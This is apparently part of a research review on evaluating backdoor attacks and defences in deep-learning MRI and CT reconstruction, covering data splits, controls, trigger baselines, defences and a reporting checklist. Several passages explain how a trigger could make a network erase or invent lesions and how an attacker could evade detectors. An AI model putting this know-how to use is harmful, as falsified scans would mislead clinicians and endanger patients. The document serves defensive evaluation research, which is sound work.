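Yang and colleagues randomly split their CT data by image, which would also be a problem in MRI. A knee scan in fastMRI has about 36 slices. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of all slices to training, the chance that all of one patient's slices go to training is 0.8³⁶, or about 0.03%. Almost every patient would then appear in both the training and test sets.

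Putting slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets can inflate the attack success rate as well as clean performance. If the network learned a false tear on slice 17 of a patient's scan, it may reproduce that tear on slice 18 from memory. A real attacker needs the false tear to appear in scans of patients who were not in the training data.

Splitting by scan is better than splitting by slice, and *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split the data by scan before extracting slices. But one patient can have two scans. The fastMRI knee data contain 796 scans without fat suppression (a setting that darkens fat) and 798 with it, so many patients may have contributed one of each. Zbontar and colleagues assigned scans to the official sets at random, so if the scans do come in pairs, a validation scan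 has about a 61% chance of having its partner in the training set. *KneePreM* avoids this overlap by splitting the annotated knees by participant, with 703 scans for training, 234 for validation and 235 for testing.

Downloaded networks can also have been trained on scans that end up in a new test set. The 1,172 annotated knees are the official fastMRI training and validation scans. If a network was trained on all 973 official training scans, a new random test set of 235 annotated scans would include about 195 from its training data.

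Poisoned examples also need to be counted by patient. One per cent of the fastMRI knee training slices is 347. These could be nearly all the slices from ten patients, which one contributor might supply, or one slice from each of 347 patients, which would require access to data from more than a third of the patients in the training set.

### Why simulated raw data look too easy

K-space calculated from a finished MRI image differs from what the scanner measured. Zbontar and colleagues warn that manufacturers' software processes the image further and that most clinical images come from scans that were already undersampled.

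*Implicit data crimes* (Shimron et al., 2022) tested how common data processing steps affect the measured error of compressed sensing, dictionary learning (which builds images from a learned set of small patterns) and a neural network. The error fell as the amount of processing rose, with an apparent improvement of 25% to 48% in some cases, although none of the methods had become better at reconstructing real scans.

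One of those processing steps is zero-padding, in which software adds empty high frequencies to k-space to make an image with more pixels. If the scanner measured 320 lines and the software padded them to 640, a researcher who simulates fourfold acceleration keeps 160 lines. If the sampling pattern keeps the central 8% and spreads the rest evenly, about 101 of those lines fall within the original 320, so the true acceleration is about 3.2. The outer region is also easy to reconstruct because the correct values there are zero. The other step that Shimron and colleagues studied was JPEG compression, which removes fine detail that the network would otherwise have to recover.

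Discarding the image's phase helps the network too. MRI produces images with complex values, but stored images usually keep only the magnitudes. The k-space of a purely real image is symmetric, so each measured line also determines the line opposite it across the centre. For a random fourfold undersampling pattern on 320 lines, this raises the number of known lines from 80 to about 124.

The symmetry could make a trigger look stronger in a backdoor study than it is. K-space simulated from a magnitude image is always symmetric, so Wang and colleagues' theory predicts that even a tiny change that breaks the symmetry could work as a trigger. The same trigger might fail in real k-space, where phase and noise break the symmetry all the time. No one seems to have tested this prediction.

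More careful simulation can help. Deveshwar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to generate realistic phase for magnitude images and added coil sensitivities from real scans. Reconstruction networks trained on the resulting data performed about as well as networks trained on real raw data. This result is encouraging for ordinary training, but the study did not involve triggers.

SKM-TEA lies somewhere in between. The scanner skipped about half of the k-space lines outside the centre, and software estimated the missing values from their neighbours. Desai and colleagues treat the result as fully sampled, which is reasonable for comparing networks. The data are less suitable for studying what the measurements can constrain, because some of the values treated as measured are estimates.

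### Six networks worth testing

A fair selection should include networks that clean up a first image as well as networks that use the raw data throughout.

| Network | Where a trigger enters | Trained parts that could carry a backdoor | Data consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net (MRI) | The zero-filled image | The whole network | None |
| MoDL (MRI) | K-space | The denoiser and the weight λ | A least-squares step after each denoising step |
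| E2E-VarNet (MRI) | K-space from each coil | The refinement networks, the coil-sensitivity network and the step sizes | A partial correction in each step |
| RED-CNN (CT) | The filtered back-projection image | The whole network | None |
| Learned primal-dual (CT) | The sinogram | Separate networks for sinogram and image updates | The networks receive the sinogram, but nothing forces agreement |
| Score-based diffusion (MRI) | K-space, through the corrections during reconstruction | The denoiser | A correction after each denoising step |

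U-Net shrinks an image in stages to capture large structures, then enlarges it. Shortcuts carry fine detail directly to the enlarging half, so a faint trigger does not have to survive the shrinking. But the single-coil fastMRI version takes only the magnitude of the zero-filled image, cropped to the centre, so a trigger that changed only the image's phase or outer edge would never reach the network.

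RED-CNN has ten layers with 5-by-5 filters and does not downsample, so each output pixel depends only on a 41-by-41-pixel area of the input. A mark in the corner of a CT image therefore cannot make the network erase a nodule in the middle. A trigger in the sinogram might still work, because filtered back-projection spreads it along lines across the image.

Learned primal-dual reads the sinogram directly. At step k it updates a sinogram-like array h and an image f:

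hₖ₊₁ = Γₖ(hₖ, Afₖ, y)

fₖ₊₁ = Λₖ(fₖ, Aᵀhₖ₊₁)

Here Γₖ and Λₖ are small trained networks, and Aᵀ maps the array back into the image. The raw data y enter at every step, so the trigger does not have to survive filtered back-projection first. Either set of networks could learn to respond to the trigger.

E2E-VarNet uses a separate network to estimate the coil sensitivities from the centre of k-space. A backdoor in that network would change how the later steps combine the coils, and a tester who examined only the refinement networks would miss it.

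Researchers still use the MRI networks as baselines. In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues used published versions of U-Net and E2E-VarNet, and in July Lyu and colleagues compared their method with versions of U-Net, VarNet and MoDL and with two diffusion methods. Heckel and colleagues describe U-Net as a common starting point and count unrolled networks among the best performers.

For CT, a 2024 benchmark of low-dose denoising supports using the older networks. It included RED-CNN and found that several algorithms performed about equally well and that progress over six years had been marginal. Gandikota and colleagues attacked learned primal-dual in the same year. A new CT study should still add a more recent network, since neither result shows which networks researchers use in 2026.

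Newer designs may add places for a backdoor. Lyu and colleagues' network also predicts where its image is likely to be wrong and gives each slice a risk score. A malicious supplier could train the network to give a low score whenever the trigger is present. A hospital that reviewed only high-risk slices would then miss the ones the backdoor had falsified.

### What exact data consistency removes

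The following is reasoning from the equations, not an experimental result.

Let u be the image that the trained part of a network proposes. An exact data-consistency step makes the smallest correction that brings u into agreement with the raw data:

x̂ = u + A⁺(y − Au)

The pseudoinverse A⁺ turns a mismatch in the data into an image correction. Now suppose that a backdoor changes the proposal from u to u + d while y stays the same. The final image changes by

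d − A⁺Ad

The correction removes A⁺Ad, the part of d that affects the measurements, and leaves only the null component of d. In single-coil MRI, it replaces the network's values with the scanner's at every measured k-space position, so a false change remains only at the positions the scanner skipped.

Under Zbontar and colleagues' sampling rule, a scan of a 320-by-320 image at fourfold acceleration measures the central 26 lines and a random 54 of the other 294. A backdoor is designed to erase a bright lesion in this image completely. How much it can erase depends on the lesion's width along the direction in which the scan skips lines, because narrow objects have more of their signal at high frequencies.

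For a rectangular lesion of uniform brightness, the calculation sums the squared Fourier values of d at the skipped positions and divides by the sum over all positions. This fraction is also the share of the lesion's average contrast that the backdoor removes, because the surviving and discarded parts of d are orthogonal. The last column repeats the calculation for eightfold acceleration, with 13 central lines and 27 others. Both columns average over random sampling patterns.

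| Lesion width | Contrast removed at fourfold acceleration | Contrast removed at eightfold acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels (1 mm) | 68% | 84% |
| 8 pixels (4 mm) | 34% | 62% |
| 32 pixels (16 mm) | 7% | 13% |

The protection is strong for a large lesion and weak for a thin tear. At fourfold acceleration, an 8-pixel lesion 0.20 brighter than its surroundings would still be about 0.13 brighter, while a tear 2 pixels wide would lose most of its contrast. The same tear would be much harder to erase if it ran lengthwise in the undersampled direction, because it would then count as a wide object.

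An attacker could compensate by training the network to overshoot. If the proposal u darkens the 8-pixel lesion by 2.9 times its contrast, enough of the change survives to bring the lesion's average contrast to zero. However, the scan measures the central k-space line, which fixes the total brightness of each image row in the undersampled direction, so any brightness taken from the lesion must reappear elsewhere in the same rows. The total squared strength of the resulting ripples could be up to 1.9 times that of the original lesion. Spread over the rest of those rows, that is about 0.04 per pixel, which a radiologist might easily mistake for ordinary aliasing.

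Extra coils should limit the false changes an attacker can introduce, because each coil provides more information about the same missing frequencies, but only if the data-consistency step uses that information properly. Lyu and colleagues copy the measured values into each coil's k-space and then combine the coil images into one. The combined image may not reproduce every measured value exactly, so it may retain part of a false change that the measurements could have ruled out.

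### How the protection weakens

Many networks use soft data consistency, which balances the raw data against the network's proposal. MoDL's version minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − u‖²

In single-coil MRI, a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the false change then remains at the measured positions, and all of it remains at the unmeasured positions. The backdoor removes 40% of the 8-pixel lesion's contrast with λ = 0.1 and 67% with λ = 1, up from 34%. MoDL learns λ during training, so whoever controls the training also controls the strength of the protection.

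E2E-VarNet offers even less protection. Nothing checks the output of the trained refinement in its final step, so a backdoor there could change measured frequencies as freely as skipped ones. If a hospital had the raw data, it could in principle add an exact projection after the network, using software from a different supplier.

Designers choose soft consistency mainly because an exact step copies measurement noise into the image, while a soft step lets the network remove some of it. But the same tolerance can hide a false change. If the noise in each k-space value has a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where the image's peak is 1, its squared magnitude sums to about 10 over 25,600 measured values. Erasing the 8-pixel lesion without any correction would add about 1.7 to that sum. A tester who did not know the noise level to within about 16% could mistake this increase for noise.

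In low-dose CT, noise is a larger problem than missing measurements. A scan with many angles leaves little of the image completely unmeasured, but it measures some fine patterns so weakly that noise hides them. The simple split between measured and unmeasured components that works for single-coil MRI is therefore only a rough guide for CT.

The derivation also assumes the raw data are genuine. When the trigger is a change t to the raw data, the network receives y + t, and data consistency pulls the image towards the altered data. If t contains the measured part of the false change, exact consistency will preserve the false change in full. For the 8-pixel lesion, such a trigger would lower the zero-filled image's PSNR against the original only to about 48 dB. But the trigger would have to match the position and shape of each patient's lesion, so a single stored pattern would not be enough.

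Exact data consistency preserves the part of a fixed trigger that lies at measured positions, so the trigger leaves a faint pattern in the final image along with the false change. Using a scan setting, such as the sampling pattern, as the trigger avoids this problem.

### Matching tests to data and networks

| Question | Dataset | Networks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a trigger in real k-space erase or invent a tear? | fastMRI knees with fastMRI+, split by patient | U-Net, MoDL, E2E-VarNet | One viewing direction and one radiologist's labels |
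| How much of a false change does data consistency remove? | fastMRI knees, single-coil and multi-coil | U-Net with and without a final projection; MoDL at several values of λ | The single-coil data are calculated from multi-coil scans |
| Does a backdoor survive retraining on another hospital's scans? | Train on fastMRI, retrain and test on SKM-TEA | MoDL, E2E-VarNet | 36 test patients and partly estimated k-space |
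| Does a triggered network invent lesions in healthy people? | Calgary-Campinas | U-Net, E2E-VarNet | No lesions to erase |
| Can a trigger in k-space activate a backdoored diffusion prior? | fastMRI knees or brains | Score-based diffusion | Slow reconstruction limits the number of test scans |
| Does a trigger work on real CT projections? | Mayo low-dose CT | RED-CNN, learned primal-dual | Few patients for each part of the body |
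| How many poisoned patients does a CT attack need? | LoDoPaB-CT | RED-CNN, learned primal-dual | Simulated sinograms |
| Does the published raw-data attack on a classifier work in new patients? | COVID-19 low-dose CT, split by patient | Filtered back-projection followed by a classifier | Unclear origin of the sinograms; no marked lesions |

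## Baselines and controls for a fair comparison

An attack success rate of 90% may include false images that the backdoor did not cause. The trigger might disturb any network, the backdoored network might reconstruct badly even without the trigger, or the threshold for success might be too loose. A tester can separate these causes by running a clean network and a backdoored one on clean and triggered versions of the same scans.

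### The two-by-two control

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor that erases lesions. The test set has 100 patients with one lesion each, and an attack succeeds if the lesion's contrast falls below a threshold the tester set in advance. The percentages below are invented and give the share of lesions that disappear by this definition.

| | Clean raw data | Triggered raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 2% | 35% |
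| Backdoored network | 4% | 90% |

The clean network loses 2% of lesions on clean data. A much higher figure would mean the threshold is too loose or this kind of network loses lesions even without an attack. The backdoored network loses 4% on clean data, so poisoned training did little harm to ordinary scans. If it lost 40%, the network would be bad at showing lesions in general, and a hospital might notice.

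The 35% matters most, because it is the trigger's effect on a network with no backdoor. Subtracting it from 90% leaves 55 percentage points. The backdoored network also loses slightly more lesions without the trigger, so the effect that needs both the backdoor and the trigger is

(90 − 4) − (35 − 2) = 53 percentage points

A study should still report all four numbers, because the difference can understate the backdoor's effect when the clean network already loses most lesions. If the clean network loses 85% of lesions on triggered data and the backdoored network loses 90%, the difference is only 5 points, but the backdoor has erased a third of the remaining lesions.

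Some classifier studies already test a clean model on triggered images as a control. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls the clean model's attack success rate (ASR) on these images ASR-Baseline. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measures the backdoor by the difference in ASR between backdoored and clean models on the same triggered samples.

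The clean network should match the backdoored one in everything except the poison. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, define such a twin as the same training run, with the same random seed and schedule, but with each poisoned example replaced by its original. They also show how an unmatched setting can distort results, using BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for backdoored classifiers. BackdoorBench trained the victim networks for three of its sixteen attacks on a schedule meant for much longer runs, so the learning rate never fell and the networks ended up less accurate than they should have been.

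Fine-tuning and two related defences seemed to improve networks that had not been fully trained. Xu and colleagues ran the same defences on matching networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. For one of the three attacks, the defences raised the matching networks' accuracy by 1.84 percentage points under the benchmark's training schedule and lowered it by 0.78 points under a normal one. The defences appeared to help because training was unfinished, not because they removed a backdoor. The main experiments used classifiers of small photographs, but testers could make the same mistake with a half-trained reconstruction network.

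If an acquisition trigger is an unusual sampling pattern, the clean network may fail on it just because the pattern is unfamiliar. The clean network's training data should therefore include that pattern as often as the backdoored network's data do, but with correct reference images.

### Baselines and what they isolate

A new attack also needs to be compared with other attacks. The first four rows of this table list triggers that the tester plants as backdoors, each in a separate network.

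| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Does the attack need a sophisticated trigger at all? |
| Blended pattern | Does it help to spread the trigger over the whole input? |
| Frequency trigger | Does it help to choose particular spatial frequencies? |
| Optimised trigger | What does the attacker gain by computing the trigger from a network? |
| Random pattern of equal energy | Does the trigger's shape matter, or only its strength? |
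| Test-time perturbation of equal size on the clean network | What could the attacker do without a backdoor? |
| Classical reconstruction of the triggered raw data | Did the trigger itself remove or add the detail? |

An MRI study should say whether its patch covers image pixels or k-space values, and preferably test both.

A blended pattern should not contain the target output. Jiang and colleagues blended the bug picture into the input at a ratio of 0.1 and also used it as the target, so the network could partly succeed by amplifying the picture already in its input. A pattern containing a faint false lesion would have the same problem.

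*Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) describes frequency triggers for networks that compress and rebuild photographs, a task fairly close to reconstruction. The researchers add the triggers in the discrete cosine transform, a frequency representation common in ordinary image compression, and attack both the compressed file size and the quality of the rebuilt picture. In MRI, such a trigger should change only k-space positions that the scanner measures, since software could easily reset the others to zero.

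The random pattern has two uses. Training a separate network with it as the trigger tests whether a carefully designed shape works better than noise of the same strength. Feeding it to a network with a different trigger tests whether the backdoor responds to that trigger in particular or to any disturbance of that size. In the wireless experiment by Wan and colleagues, strong enough random noise produced the target image on its own. A tester should draw several random patterns, because one might resemble the trigger by chance.

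The test-time comparison should include both a perturbation computed for each patient and a single pattern used for all patients. The single pattern, like the one Gandikota and colleagues computed for CT, more closely resembles a fixed trigger. Both searches need enough effort for the comparison to be fair. The method of Buğday and colleagues starts from a random perturbation and keeps the best result it finds, so a tester can repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result overall.

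Testers can use classical reconstruction to check how much evidence of the lesions remains in the triggered scan. In the invented example, if compressed sensing loses 3% of lesions on clean data and 5% on triggered data, the trigger has left the lesions mostly intact, and the networks are responsible for any additional losses. If compressed sensing lost 80% on triggered data, the trigger itself would have removed most of the evidence, and the backdoor would add little. Testers also need the clean figure because classical methods blur some small lesions at high acceleration, even without a trigger.

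### What to hold equal

Every attack in the comparison should have the same access, because otherwise the results partly reflect differences in access. An optimised trigger may require the victim's weights, while a patch requires no access to the model. If the attacker using the optimised trigger also controls the training loss, the attacker using the patch should too.

Architecture, training time and poisoning rate should also match, and the poisoned scans should come from the same patients. Training time can matter a great deal. Truong and Le (2025) report in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that refining a trigger after the first round of backdoor training let them cut the number of training passes by a factor of 10 to 20. Two triggers could therefore look very different after a short run but similar after a long one.

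A comparison that matches triggers by energy needs to state whether energy is measured in the image or in the data the scanner collects. For example, a 16-by-16-pixel patch that adds 0.1 to each pixel it covers in a 320-by-320 image has an energy, or sum of squared changes, of 256 × 0.1² = 2.56. A random pattern spread over the whole image has the same energy if it changes each pixel by about 0.005. At fourfold acceleration under the fastMRI sampling rule, about 89% of the patch's energy falls on measured lines because the patch consists mostly of low frequencies. Only 25% of the random pattern's energy does, so the patch has about 3.5 times as much energy in the collected data.

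For an attack on raw data, the sensible choice is to match energy at the measured positions, as a fraction of the energy of the scan:

relative trigger energy = ‖t‖² / ‖y‖²

For data from several coils, the sums run over all coils. A study should also report the largest change to any single value, since a trigger can have a conspicuous spike even if its total energy is low.

In the photo experiments, Jiang and colleagues did not match the energy of their noise and optimised triggers. The noise trigger had a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels, while the optimised trigger was limited to 15 levels per pixel, so the noise had at least 1.8 times the energy, apart from any lost to clipping. The noise trigger made all five denoisers output the bug but badly harmed clean performance in three of them. A weaker noise trigger might have done less harm.

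Tuning effort is the easiest of these controls to overlook. Yang and colleagues tried five strengths for their own trigger but report no such search for the competing attacks. A fair rule is to try the same number of settings for each attack, choose one using validation patients, and run it once on the test patients. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) also list biased choice of settings among the field's main problems.

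### Curves instead of single points

The ranking of two attacks can depend on the poisoning rate at which they are compared. Suppose trigger A succeeds in 95% of patients at a poisoning rate of 10% and in 10% of patients at a rate of 1%, while trigger B succeeds in 85% and 60% at the same rates. A supplier who controls the training data would prefer A, but a contributor who can alter only a few scans in a shared dataset would do much better with B.

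An evaluation should also plot attack success rate against trigger strength for both the backdoored and the clean network. A stronger trigger may raise the success rate because it disturbs every network more. If the backdoored network's rate rises from 60% to 97% as the trigger gets stronger, and the clean network's rises from 5% to 85%, the backdoor's contribution, measured as the difference between the two, falls from 55 percentage points to 12.

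A tester can vary the trigger's strength during training or only afterwards. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on clean scans changed with the strength of the trigger, so they evidently trained a new classifier for each strength. This method shows which strengths an attacker can plant. Training with one strength and varying it only afterwards shows how precisely the attacker must reproduce the trigger in a real scanner. This second test takes little compute because the tester can run the same trained networks at as many strengths as needed. For example, four poisoning rates with three training runs each require only twelve networks, regardless of how many strengths are tested.

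Classifier researchers can test far more configurations than researchers working on reconstruction models. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* reports 122,236 experiments covering 16 defences, three poisoning rates and three amounts of clean data for the defender. Nobody will run that many experiments with an unrolled MRI network, but most groups that train these networks could train a dozen.

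### Patients, training runs and chance

The unit of evidence in a medical test is the patient, because slices from one patient tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a tester takes ten slices from each of 32 patients, and outcomes within a patient have a correlation of 0.8. The 320 slices then contain about as much information as

320 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 39 independent slices

The number of patients limits claims of safety as well as claims of success. If a backdoored network reconstructs clean scans of 32 patients without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/32), or about 9%. Treating the 320 slices from these patients as independent would give 0.9%, which is too low by a factor of ten. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 patients without a failure, far more than the 36 test patients in SKM-TEA.

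The simplest remedy is to count one outcome per patient. When patients have different numbers of lesions, the tester can instead draw whole patients at random with replacement, recalculate the success rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. The tester then reports the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Testing on more patients does not reduce the random variation between training runs. Suppose three runs, differing only in random seed, reach success rates of 80%, 90% and 94%. Their average is 88%, and the usual 95% interval is plus or minus 18 points, which extends past 100%. Three runs are enough to show that an attack is unstable, but not to measure its success rate precisely. Xu and colleagues used eleven runs and found that one pruning defence reduced the accuracy of matching, never-poisoned models by an average of 2.49 points, with an interval from 0.39 to 4.60. A single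 run could have suggested that the defence barely affected accuracy or that it reduced accuracy considerably. The clean network also needs repeated runs, because the backdoor's effect is the difference between the clean and backdoored networks.

Results from one trigger may not apply to another. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested objects worn on the face as triggers for face recognition. On one network, most triggers succeeded at least 98% of the time, but one succeeded only 69% of the time. Another trigger succeeded 98% of the time on that network and 81% on a different one. Optimised triggers add further variation, because a search from a new starting point may find a different pattern.

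Testing several triggers and reporting only the best result can overstate that trigger's success rate. If seven triggers all have a true success rate of 80%, and their errors on 36 test patients are independent, the best will score about 89% on average. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the trigger on validation patients and reporting its score on test patients.

### Adapting defences to reconstruction

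An evaluation should include defences, because an attack that any routine precaution removes is not much of a threat. Many standard defences assume a classifier. For each class, for example, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that pushes every input into that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. A reconstruction network has no classes, and Truong and Le point out that searching the space of possible images this way is nearly infeasible.

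STRIP, another classifier defence, overlays a suspicious input with clean ones. If the predicted class hardly changes, the input probably carries a trigger that overrides everything else. Jiang and colleagues adapted it to denoising by overlaying each test photograph with 400 clean ones and measuring the LPIPS distance between the outputs. Clean and triggered photographs gave very similar distances, which they attribute to the overlay destroying their trigger. Even if the trigger survived, an attack that erases lesions would still produce outputs that look like different patients, and STRIP relies on the outputs looking alike.

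The same assumption limits several defences for diffusion models. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a trigger that makes a model's outputs resemble one another, then removes the channels that respond to it. The paper found that clean models have such triggers too, although the resulting images usually make no sense to a person. Testing only backdoored models would have missed false alarms, so the paper tests the method on 177 clean models as well as 196 backdoored ones. It reports close to 100% accuracy.

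A backdoor can also have several targets or change only part of the image. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), a study of such attacks, adapted an existing defence called Elijah by restricting its search to the altered region. It repeated the search five times per setting and counted a recovered trigger as a success only if it produced the backdoor's output more often than clean noise did. Both changes would suit a search for a lesion-erasing trigger.

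For reconstruction, a tester could look for a faint pattern t that changes the network's images by more than the pattern itself can explain:

maximise over t: the average of ‖F(yᵢ + t) − F(yᵢ) − C(t)‖², with ‖t‖ no larger than a set limit

Here yᵢ is the raw data of patient i, and C is a linear method such as zero-filling, which shows the pattern as an image. Clean networks will also have high-scoring patterns, so the tester would have to run the search on several of them to decide what score counts as suspicious. For small lesions, the score should be the largest change in any small region, not the sum over the image. This is only a proposal, and no published work seems to have tested anything like it in MRI or CT.

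Newer backdoor defenses for diffusion models are worth trying on diffusion priors. Truong and Le combine evidence from many denoising steps, whereas Elijah uses only the first step. They found that Elijah and TERD, another earlier method, often failed when the attacker had poisoned few examples or used a complicated trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) presents a way to detect and remove backdoors based on the consistency of noise over time. These methods would need changes when the trigger enters through the raw data instead of the starting noise.

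Fine-tuning and pruning need no class labels. *BadDepth* (2025), an attack on networks that estimate distance from a photograph, survived five rounds of fine-tuning. In *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which studies text-to-image models, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor gradually. Full fine-tuning weakened it more than training only a small set of added weights. A study should therefore plot the attack's success against the amount of fine-tuning and state how many clean scans the defender had.

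The tester has to decide when to stop pruning. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* stops once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%. A similar limit on PSNR would be dangerous in reconstruction, because erasing the lesion in the earlier example lowered PSNR by only 0.17 dB. The stopping rule should also limit the loss of lesion contrast on clean scans.

Input compression is harder to adapt to raw data. Jiang and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, reduced photographs to fewer brightness levels or compressed them before passing them to the network. In the earlier MRI example, the centre of k-space had a value of 80 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02. Storing values from −80 to 80 in 8 bits gives steps of 0.63, about 30 times the noise, so most of the fine detail would round to zero. A fair version would use finer steps for weaker signals. The tester should also compress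 the clean network's input. With *BadDepth*, compression to 60% quality seriously harmed normal performance but left the backdoor strong.

Consistency checks, including the cyclic check by Saberi and colleagues, were designed for reconstruction, so they need less change. Their thresholds must be set using clean scans of the same kind, and scores should be computed for small regions as well as the whole scan.

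### Scoring a defence

Evaluations of a defence should compare clean and backdoored networks before and after treatment. In the BackdoorBench tests by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.01 points in the backdoored networks and 0.13 in their clean twins. A defence called SAU lowered it by 1.39 points in the backdoored networks and 2.70 in the clean twins. A hospital that applied SAU to every network as a precaution would therefore lose more accuracy in its clean networks than the usual figure, measured on backdoored networks, suggests.

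Xu and colleagues caution against attributing the difference between the two losses solely to removing the backdoor, since the networks start from different levels of accuracy. They recommend reporting the clean twin's loss beside the usual figure, without any correction.

The amount of clean data matters just as much. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with retraining, lowered the accuracy of clean twins by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A defence can also appear to succeed by badly damaging the network. The defence ABL removed the backdoor in all eleven runs with a patch trigger but lowered the clean twins' accuracy by 33 points.

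Detectors should be compared at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Awakening the Hydra* reports detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. This score depends on how common triggered scans are. A detector that flags 90% of triggered scans and 5% of clean ones has an F1 score of 92% in a test with 100 of each. In a hospital where 10 of 10,000 scans carry the trigger, the same detector would find 9 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, for an F1 score of about 3%.

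A fair comparison reports each defence's detection rate at the same false-alarm rate, such as 1% of clean scans. The alarm threshold must be set on clean scans from patients outside the test set, and 32 patients are too few for a 1% target because one false alarm is already 3%. A defence that examines whole networks needs enough clean networks for the same reason.

### When each side knows the other

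If an attack evades a defence run at its default settings, we know only that an unprepared defender would miss it. The evaluation should let the defender adapt the defence to reconstruction and to the suspected type of trigger, without revealing the exact trigger.

The attacker should then get the same opportunity. One who trains the network can add the defence's score to the training loss:

L = a·L_clean + b·L_backdoor + c·L_defence

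Here L_defence is large when the defence rates triggered scans as suspicious. Raising c makes the attack harder to detect, but may weaken it or harm clean performance. Plotting attack success and clean performance against c shows how much of each the attacker loses by evading detection. If the success rate drops from 90% to 20% before the attack evades the detector, the defence is still useful.

Defence papers often don't test against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Only about 58% of the 183 works that Abad and colleagues reviewed consider such an attacker. Attackers can also adapt to routine processing, as *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) discusses. Published defences can help attackers too, since Truong and Le use the same search to recover triggers and to strengthen them.

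Evaluations should still include simple attacks, because a defence that resists a sophisticated trigger may not resist a crude one. Abad and colleagues found that a plain patch still succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence that clusters the training data.

### A reporting checklist

The table applies these requirements to the two closest studies with detailed results, the raw-data attack on a CT classifier and the image-to-image attack on photographs. The abstract by Taneja and colleagues reports a comparison of heuristic and optimised triggers but none of the other items. Other studies partly fill some of the gaps. Wan and colleagues fed the same noise to clean and backdoored decoders, and Guo and colleagues varied the poisoning rate.

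| Item | Yang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored models on clean inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Clean model on triggered inputs | No | No |
| A patch and at least one other rival trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Random pattern of equal energy | No | Partly; the noise trigger was stronger than the optimised one |
| Test-time perturbation of equal size on the clean model | No | No |
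| Classical reconstruction of triggered data | Yes; they used no other kind | No |
| Equal trigger energy in a stated domain | No | No |
| Results at several poisoning rates | No; they do not state the rate | No, but they varied the weight of the backdoor loss |
| Results at several trigger strengths | Yes, for their own trigger | No |
| More than one architecture | No | Yes, five |
| Separate patients for training and testing | No; they split by image | Not applicable |
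| Several training runs, with intervals | No | No |
| Tests against defences | No | Yes; fine-tuning, compression, fewer brightness levels and STRIP |
| The same defences on a clean model | No | No |
| Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | No | No |
| An attacker who adapts to the defence | No | No |
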